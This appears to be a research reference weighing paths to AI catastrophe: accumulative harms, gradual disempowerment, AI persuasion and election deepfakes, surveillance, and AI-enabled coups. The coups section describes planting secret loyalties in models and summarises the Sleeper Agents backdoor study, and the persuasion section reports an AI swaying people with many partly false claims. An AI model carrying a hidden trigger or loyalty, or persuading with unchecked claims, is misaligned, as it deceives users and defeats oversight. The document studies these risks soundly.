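Kasirzadeh borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a fault in an AI model. It then spreads to other systems that depend on the model. Next, the failures cascade, as each one overloads something else or an error returns to its source and grows. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

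She follows this process through three subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work, and most of the gains go to people who already have the means to adapt. In politics, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Military uses of AI change how states relate to each other and which technologies they choose to develop. Each subsystem affects the others. For instance, a government that loses tax revenue as jobs disappear might cut spending on hospitals just as a rival's new weapons push it to spend more on defence.

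### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but political constraints and companies' resistance to higher taxes have kept it inadequate. The richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

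A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse and riots begin. Citizens who have learned to distrust everything they see do not cooperate with attempts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications make more errors because conditions have changed. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh claims that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, though not a certainty.

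The scenario illustrates well how one harm could block the remedy for another. It is less useful as evidence that small harms can end civilisation, because several of its components are not small. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but the scenario's simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be the worst cyberattack in history. Readers cannot tell how much of the disaster comes from the weakened society and how much from the attack. Kasirzadeh also doesn't explain why engineers could not restore the grids within months. If they could, the wars would have to cause most of the lasting damage.

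Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's, and that Covid-19 showed how a crisis in one region can quickly disrupt economies and daily life everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about speed, but it is also an example of recovery. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level in 2021, and the connections that spread the disruption were also used to distribute vaccines.

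The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything, and so useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it leads researchers to study how harms interact and where to look for early signs of trouble. She accepts that the necessary monitoring does not yet exist and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Her answer is a good reason to do the research, but the objection stands until somebody does it.

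A related argument is easier to test because its parts are separate. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks it into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will interact, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Interaction has a definite meaning here:

harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The same attack in April 2020, when hospitals were full of Covid patients, would probably have done much more damage.

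Bales finds good support for the first claim, though he notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. He says he is looking for plausible failures, as NASA does before a space mission. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways things could go well, and he does not try to show that catastrophe is probable. An adviser can cite him for the view that the danger deserves study, but not for any estimate of its size.

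### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that requires neither misuse nor a final shock. They first explain why institutions serve people. People have some explicit control, such as voting and choosing where to buy, and some implicit control, because institutions depend on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight in its army, and a company needs workers, so neither can ignore them completely.

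If AI can do this work more cheaply, the dependence weakens. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts arrive sooner. This is a structural risk, since nobody wants to take power from the public and each decision may be sensible by itself. Citizens can still vote, but strikes and tax revolts have lost their force, so the government has less reason to care what they want. The changes also reinforce each other, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence culture and politics.

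Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by income from a resource such as oil and therefore depends less on its taxpayers. Several such governments give their citizens little say. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. Similarly, retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their votes. Neither example is conclusive, because Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among people whom the state needs. But both suggest that established rights can outlast the economic dependence that helped to create them.

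The argument covers two outcomes that differ greatly in severity. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though their living standards may still rise. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs. Absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent and worldwide. It is harder to say whether a comfortable population with no power over its future would count as a case of lasting oppression, because that depends on how much self-government matters compared with welfare.

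*Gradual Disempowerment* is about humans losing influence in the economy, culture and the state. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) focuses on one part of that loss, in which AI displaces human labour and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. On that account, much of the remedy has to come after developers release their systems, by controlling how society adopts AI and supporting people who lose their income. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) connects job losses to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and adds that poorer learning and unequal access to AI could also polarise society.

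### A toy model of damage and repair

A simple model shows what the accumulative argument needs in order to work. The model is this reference's own, and all its figures are invented. Suppose that society starts with a resilience of 100. AI-related harms remove 6 points a year, and repair restores 4. After *t* years:

resilience = 100 − (6 − 4) × *t*

Repair includes anything that restores the capacity to cope, such as new laws, better software and retrained workers. Shocks vary in size, with small ones common and large ones rare. If their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, the chance that any given shock exceeds society's resilience, and so causes unrecoverable collapse, is:

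P(collapse) = e^(−resilience/20)

The chance starts at e^(−5), or 0.7%. After 20 years, resilience has fallen to 60 and the chance has risen to e^(−3), or 5.0%, even though the shocks have not become larger or more frequent. If repair restored 6 points a year instead of 4, resilience would stay at 100 and the chance would stay at 0.7%.

The dispute is therefore about whether society repairs harm as fast as it occurs, so listing more harms cannot settle it. Repair may also speed up or slow down over time. Kasirzadeh expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken as damage builds up, for example because a divided parliament passes fewer laws. Her critics expect people to respond more strongly as the damage becomes obvious. The table compares these possibilities, with harm fixed at 6 points a year.

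| Points repaired each year | Resilience after 20 years | Chance that a shock exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 4% of remaining resilience, so repair weakens with damage | 40 | 13% |
| 4, plus a tenth of the resilience lost so far | 82 | 1.6% |

In the last case, resilience stops falling by itself at 80, where repair has risen to 6 points a year, and the chance of collapse never exceeds 1.8%.

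The result also depends on the assumed distribution of shock sizes. Under the exponential distribution, a fall in resilience from 100 to 60 multiplies the danger by about seven. But extreme wars and pandemics may be more common than that distribution implies. If the chance of exceeding a given size were inversely proportional to the size, the same fall would raise the danger by only two-thirds. Lost resilience makes the most difference when only the very largest shocks could overwhelm society and such shocks are rare.

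### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves their values outside the scope of her paper. Without those values, nobody can say how close today's society is to collapse. In the toy model, if a society starts with a resilience of 200 and loses 40 points over 20 years, the danger rises from 0.0045% to 0.034%. It grows by the same factor as before but remains tiny. Evidence that AI is damaging trust or employment shows the direction of change, but the size of the risk also depends on how much resilience is left.

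Bank stress tests offer a partial answer. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, models accumulating risk on banking crises. Over several decades, banks reduced the cash they kept in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked robust until it reached a tipping point. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to calculate how banks would fare in a sudden downturn. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI. A regulator can require larger reserves after a bad stress test without knowing exactly where the tipping point lies.

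She also explains why a vague threshold makes precaution difficult. A regulator who considers AI systems one at a time will usually find that each offers clear benefits and adds very little risk, and so can approve a thousand systems that are dangerous together. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in people's daily use of AI, where harm can build up without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that such harm occurs in every system.

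The financial comparison is limited because nobody has the equivalent of a bank's balance sheet for a society's ability to survive. Regulators have seen many banks fail, but there is no record of worldwide collapses to check such a measure against. The 2008 crisis also ended in recovery after governments and central banks intervened.

### A story that can fit any outcome

Critics can also object that no possible event would refute the argument. If public trust falls, a supporter can call it erosion. If trust and the economy both seem healthy, the supporter can say that the fragility is hidden, as it was in the banks. Kasirzadeh's graph of the accumulative path shows temporary recoveries interrupting a general decline, and its time axis has no units, so a decade of improvement would be consistent with it.

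The hypothesis could still be true. Engineers reason in much the same way about metal fatigue, where a bridge carries traffic normally until a crack reaches a critical length. But they can measure the crack and have tested similar beams until they broke. The accumulative argument has a plausible mechanism but no comparable measurements or tests. It is reasonable grounds for research and cheap precautions, but a funder should be wary of anyone who attaches a precise probability to it.

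### Whether societies would adapt

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most developed case that people would respond. Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that increases the danger, and for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past reactions to new technology suggest that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

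He also doubts the same decline would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls more tightly how companies deploy AI. If one region's institutions failed, those elsewhere might still function and send help.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong for Kasirzadeh, who mentions corrective feedback and asks when it could no longer contain a crisis. Her 2040 scenario also includes a failed attempt at a basic income. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it. His point is better understood as a challenge to explain why opposition would fail, which neither paper does in much detail.

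Examples of repair are easy to find for AI. Screening companies corrected their software before *Science* published the attack on it, and the White House has since tightened the rules on synthetic DNA. These examples show that societies respond, but not that they respond fast enough. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and Britain took decades to pass effective factory laws. A society facing faster change might not have that long.

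Resistance can also do damage. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from conflict over AI, including conflict that starts because people expect a more powerful system. Strikes, sabotage and repression would reduce a society's ability to cope with a pandemic. If he is right, a smooth, passive decline is less likely, but a society in open conflict would not necessarily be safer.

### What would count against the argument

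The absence of a collapse so far is very weak evidence against the accumulative hypothesis, which also predicts no collapse until the trigger. For a useful test, researchers would have to specify in advance an observation that the hypothesis makes less likely. The following tests are this reference's own suggestions.

Recovery time is probably the best measure to start with, since it reflects resilience more directly than the number of harms does. If AI-assisted cyberattacks tripled by 2030 but hospitals, payment systems and power companies still restored their services as quickly as they do now, repair would be keeping pace in those services. If restoration took longer each year despite greater spending, that would support the argument that smaller harms could add up to collapse. The comparison has to be between attacks of similar severity, because a stronger attack can cause a longer outage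 even when defenses haven't weakened.

To test whether harms interact, researchers could compare places that suffered a cyberattack and a wave of false information in the same month with similar places that suffered only one of the two. If the combined damage was repeatedly no greater than the sum of the separate damages, that would count against Bales's second claim. The harms could still add up, but they would not amplify one another as Kasirzadeh's cascade requires.

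Regular exercises could help reveal hidden fragility. A government could rehearse a month without electronic payments, or a pandemic during which fake messages attributed to health officials circulate, and repeat the exercise every two years. Steady or improving results would count against the claim that resilience is falling unnoticed. They would be weaker evidence about resilience to a worldwide shock, which no exercise can fully reproduce.

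Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking gradual disempowerment with measures such as AI's share of economic output. That share alone can't show whether they are right, because they argue that people could lose influence as it grows. The strongest evidence against them would be a country where AI did most of the productive work, but households kept their share of national income and voters could still remove the government and pass laws that the largest AI companies opposed. No such country exists yet. Until AI does far more of the work, the fact that people still vote and earn wages is only weak evidence that they would keep their influence.

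## Testing whether AI is eroding public knowledge and concentrating power

Warnings that AI will ruin public knowledge usually combine three claims: AI persuades people, people come to believe more falsehoods as a result, and societies lose the ability to act on shared facts. Each of the first two can be true while the next is false. For example, a chatbot that convinces a smoker they should quit has persuaded them of something true. A country where millions of people wrongly believe that an election was rigged may still count its votes correctly and hand over power on time. The third claim is the hardest to test, but it matters most for survival, because a society that can't agree on whether an epidemic is happening will struggle to stop it.

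### Persuasion by AI and by skilled people

The best evidence for the first claim comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers are at AISI or the University of Oxford. They published the paper in June and later added a follow-up survey.

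In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for comparison, an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, participants rated the position again.

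The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

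| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. In February 2025, Bales still described AI-written text as roughly as persuasive as text by people, so AI's advantage in persuasion either is new or has only recently been measured.

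Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

In these conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

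The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They detected no effect on a second donation decision.

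To estimate what such results mean for a country, one also has to know how many people the persuader reaches:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × average shift among them

If a campaign got 2% of adults to hold one of these conversations, the shift in average opinion would be 0.26 points at first and about 0.04 points some months later. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test that. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas a campaign would have to get strangers to chat about policy for 15 minutes unpaid.

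### Synthetic content in the elections of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to mislead voters on a large scale. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in a database of AI-made political content that *WIRED* magazine compiled that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that content similar to the deceptive cases would usually have been cheap to make without AI.

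The best-known American fake of 2024 fits their conclusion. That January, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. A competent impressionist could have recorded the same message. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, also judged that AI had no outsized role in that year's misinformation, because people trying to deceive voters still mostly used older methods such as staged or mislabelled pictures.

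The review has two limitations. A database of known fakes can't include any that nobody detected. The cost of one fake is also a poor basis for estimating the cost of ten thousand different ones, each written for a particular reader, which is the case where AI would save the most.

### The American midterms of November 2026

American campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-made political advertisements before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* puts the number of advertisements at close to 300. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

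More than 90% of the money spent on AI advertisements supported Republicans, but Democrats won by a wide margin. Talarico was among the winners. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who thought the advertisements had done little, partly because many were absurd. This is informed opinion, since Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The result does show that a very large advantage in AI advertising was not enough for an unpopular party to win.

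The judgement that AI advertisements look absurd may also reflect how researchers find them. The Wesleyan Media Project, which produced the spending figures, followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for visible signs of AI, and it calls the result an undercount (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). These methods would be most likely to miss realistic advertisements without disclaimers. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no such disclaimer.

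Foreign governments also used AI, with little visible success. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI found Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 articles in real news outlets. CNA reports that most of the articles concerned US-Iran relations, and that three China-linked groups of accounts on X attracted attention mainly from within their own circles. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes fake videos about Talarico and another Democratic candidate, Sherrod Brown. X removed the first posts, but copies remained, some with hundreds of shares.

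Several of the falsehoods that spread on election day seem to have needed no AI. UA.News' *FBI Debunks False Claim of 20,000 Stolen Ballots in Texas* (2026) relays a New York Times report on an invented FBI raid in Houston. The story began with a user who had fewer than 3,000 followers, and it drew over 400,000 views on X. Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* describes how people cited a real failure of ballot scanners in New York State as evidence of Democratic cheating. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) traces another claim to a real 2024 press conference that people presented as new.

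### Whether demand or supply limits falsehood

Kapoor and Narayanan explain such cases by arguing that demand limits political falsehood more than supply does. A person who wants to believe that the other party cheats may have half an hour a day to read about it, and the internet already contains more such stories than anyone could read, so ten thousand more hardly matter. It matters more whether someone the reader trusts passes a story on. If they are right, AI won't do much to spread political falsehood just by making it easier to produce.

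The midterms fit this argument well. The Houston story was a few sentences that anyone could have typed, and it spread because many people were ready to believe it.

However, the argument relies on people's existing beliefs being more or less fixed, and the newer persuasion results weaken it. Unlike a fake picture, a chatbot can answer objections. Among participants who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of people. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments by Thomas Costello and others in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy beliefs, and earlier experiments in which chatbots talked people out of such beliefs.

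Reaching people is still an obstacle for a campaign that has to find an audience, but much less of one for companies whose chatbots people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people use such chatbots every week. Whether they end up with more false beliefs depends largely on the answers developers train the models to give.

The evidence on those answers is fairly reassuring. An experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot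 for information about the 2026 election. If each of them asked one question about voting, roughly one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer, which is too few to mislead the country as a whole but could matter in a very close race.

The demand argument therefore still holds for fake pictures and posts, but it is less reassuring about chatbots. A developer or a government could use them to change what people believe at a scale no canvassing firm can match.

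### What misuse mostly consists of

Election fakes are only one kind of misuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases whose editors review each report by hand. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, how they were harmed, and the cause or causes.

In 198 incidents, or 40%, someone deliberately used AI to harm others. Other common causes were developers' collection and use of data (86 incidents), the use of AI where people expected human work (80) and false statements by a model (56).

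Most of the malicious cases involved deepfakes. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money. Others made real people appear to say offensive things, invented scenes about politicians or current events, or made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. The victims had usually not used the AI system. The Russian video about Brown similarly attributed invented accusations to a woman who had once been his intern.

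These figures count only incidents that reach the databases, so they don't measure how often each harm occurs. Journalists are more likely to report a fake celebrity than a flaw that a company finds and fixes privately. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. The databases also record single events, so a slow loss of trust or skill would hardly appear in them, even if it were the more serious problem. The analysis is good evidence that ordinary misuse consists largely of deception and abuse aimed at particular people, but it doesn't show whether smaller harms accumulate.

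### Sexual images made without consent

Fake sexual images are a good test of whether a harm must threaten humanity to deserve attention. In October 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into nude ones. Victims can suffer fear, humiliation and damage to their education or work, and they may never know who has kept a copy.

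Li and colleagues found many incidents of this kind. Wherever they could identify the tool, it used a freely downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspect that most such services use one, though not all can. In January 2026, users of X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing these images a crime in the United States and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Li and colleagues object that this leaves victims to find the images and request their removal, and they argue for measures against the tools that create such images.

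This harm could conceivably affect human survival. Sexual fakes might drive women out of politics and journalism, which would deprive institutions of capable people and might make a future disaster harder to manage. Every step is uncertain, and the final effect would probably be small. The injury to the victims is reason enough for a ban, and it gives legislators a stronger argument than the possible effect on survival.

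An erosion of public knowledge or a concentration of power would matter even if humanity survived it, just as most criminal law deals with acts that no one thinks will end civilisation.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

People learn from fraud, false political scenes and sexual fakes that a convincing recording may be false. Someone caught on a real recording can then claim it is fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

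In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing scandals as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a scandal involving a real politician, and some then read the politician's denial. The denial won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but it had little effect when they had seen a video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, so denying video evidence may work better today.

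An episode in Gabon shows how much damage doubt alone can do. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view after a stroke, and his stiff appearance in a New Year's address at the end of 2018 led opponents to suggest that the video was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup, which failed within hours. They cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Analysts who examined the video found no proof of manipulation. Bongo's illness would have worried the soldiers even if no one had suggested the video was fake.

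People who ask a chatbot whether an image or recording is AI-generated may get a wrong answer. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own.

There is little evidence that all this has damaged a society's ability to act on shared facts. KPBS cites a survey in which 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, but people can worry about deepfakes without having been fooled by them. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which can't be seen in election results. He may well be right, but trust in American institutions had been falling for decades before generative AI, so a further decline wouldn't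 by itself show that AI was responsible.

When the ballot scanners failed in New York State, Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman whose seat was at stake, rejected the rumour that Democrats had cheated. Officials counted the ballots later. The FBI denied the Houston raid the same day. The evidence shows persuasion in a paid experiment and some false beliefs among the public, but these institutions could still establish what had happened and act on it.

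### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Persuasion is also a source of power. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could shift to campaigns and companies that can afford the best models, or to developers who decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could equally help a small charity compete with a richer rival. Force is the more serious fear, because a ruler with enough of it doesn't need to persuade anyone.

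Until now, rulers have needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them acted slowly or avoided confrontation, so lawmakers had time to vote the decree down.

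In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that went undetected as governments and armies adopted it. Or a few people could have sole access to a system far better than any other at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. It could do the work of a vast expert staff, so they would not have to recruit anyone who might object.

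A simple calculation shows why the number of participants matters. If a plot needs *n* people and each has a probability *q* of refusing or raising the alarm, then:

P(nobody refuses) = (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that each person's chance of refusing, *q*, is 2%. If a plot needs 100 people, there is a 13% chance that no one refuses. If it needs ten, the chance is 82%. Real refusals are not independent, because a soldier who sees a comrade refuse may do the same, but that also favours a plot with fewer people.

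Laboratory evidence supports one part of the argument about secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. But behaviour triggered by a date is much simpler than a loyalty that would guide a model through a coup, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a loyalty.

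Most of the argument concerns AI more capable than the systems of 2026. Language models can draft orders and analyse intelligence, but they can't occupy a television station or guard prisoners. To do without soldiers, a plotter would also need many reliable robots or autonomous weapons, and people or machines to repair them.

### Surveillance and repression so far

Governments already use AI against their own citizens, mostly through facial recognition and data analysis. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined a police app used in Xinjiang, China. The system behind the app combined information from checkpoints, phones and household electricity use, and flagged people for investigation. Officers then questioned them and sent some to detention camps. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition played an important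 part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, offers rarer evidence of an effect on protest. Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Where they had bought more of it, there was less protest in weather that usually brings people onto the streets. The study suggests that such systems help a government suppress opposition, but it can't show that the government would have fallen without them.

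Generative AI could extend surveillance from recognizing faces to interpreting language. Bales notes that language models can already infer personal facts from what people write, although nobody designed them to. He adds that this ability gives governments and companies a reason to collect more data.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about 90,000 employees and 180,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million, or about one for every 60 people. If each citizen had written 1,000 words a day online, reading it all at 250 words a minute would have taken about 133,000 people working eight-hour days. At an assumed price of ten cents per million words, a language model could process the same text for $1,600 a day.

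The documented uses of generative AI are more modest. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users had apparently used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool meant to monitor protests in Western countries for the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT did not do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not verify what the tool did in practice.

### Why surveillance may not become permanent control

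In all of these cases, people still carried out the arrests. Facial recognition reduces the number of officers needed to find a protester, but officers still have to drive to the protester's home, and they could refuse. The evidence therefore supports only part of the argument about coups, since watching people requires much less physical ability than coercing them.

Opponents of a would-be ruler can use AI too. Auditors could use it to look for secret loyalties, and journalists to search leaked documents. This protection fails if one group has a far better system than everyone else, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several institutions to share access to the most capable models. Access is already uneven. The Trump administration's decision to block the release of an Anthropic model may have reduced misuse, but it also meant that fewer people could use the model.

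A repressive government may also learn less from surveillance than it hopes. Frightened citizens hide their opinions, so the government trains its systems on data with fewer honest signs of dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the digital dictator's dilemma. It limits a government's ability to predict who will rebel, but it gives less protection to someone a camera has already recorded at a protest.

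A dictatorship can also suppress opposition for generations without AI or other new technology. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, mainly with informers, prison camps and closed borders. This makes it hard to tell how much AI adds to a regime's durability.

An existential catastrophe would require control that was both worldwide and permanent, and no documented case comes close. Bales doesn't provide evidence for such control either, because he asks what AI could do in a future where no single actor dominates the world. The existing evidence shows only that AI helps governments find and punish their opponents more easily. There is no public record of the next step, in which a government uses AI to enforce orders that its own police or soldiers have refused to carry out.

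## Putting the links together in numbers

The evidence so far doesn't rule out these paths, so the next question is how likely they are. An estimate for a whole path has to combine forecasts for its early links, which people can partly check, with a guess about the last link that can't be checked. Biological attack is the best path to work through, because experts have forecast most of it.

### From an epidemic to an existential catastrophe

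The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths for a single year. If the annual risk *a* stays constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is:

1 − (1 − *a*)^10

| Situation | Annual risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
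| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Safeguards and screening therefore remove about 7.9 percentage points of epidemic risk. The comparison has to start from 1.25% because that figure and the experts' 0.4% assume the same level of AI. The experts' better-known 1.5% assumes a different ability, so starting from it would exaggerate the benefit.

Society could very probably recover from an epidemic of this size, so the calculation also needs the chance that it could not. If one such epidemic in 100 led to an unrecoverable collapse, the safeguards would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.079 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,270. If only one in 10,000 did, they would lower it by 0.00079 percentage points, or about one chance in 127,000.

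Both of these last inputs are illustrative. Safeguards cut the forecast epidemic risk to a third of what it would otherwise be, but the choice between two made-up numbers changes the final result a hundredfold. The record of past pandemics supports the smaller number for pathogens that resemble known ones, though someone who expects attackers to use a novel pathogen might reasonably choose a larger one.

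The 2022 tournament's forecasts would give far too high a value for the missing number, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 9% and of extinction at 1%, a ratio of about one in nine. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, 8,000 times the threshold in the biological forecast.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's pandemic forecasts into annual risks. A simple way to do this for the years from 2030 to 2050 is:

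annual risk = 1 − [(1 − risk by 2050) / (1 − risk by 2030)]^(1/20)

If the forecast risk were, to use invented figures, 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, the annual risk between those dates would be about 0.21%. The paper found that both superforecasters and experts expected a higher annual risk of a genetically engineered pandemic after 2030 than before. It treats this as weak evidence, because most of the changes were much smaller than the spread of opinion. A rising annual risk can still have a large effect on a ten-year total. If the annual risk climbed in equal steps from 0.3% in the first year to 1.25% in the tenth, the total would be 7.5%.

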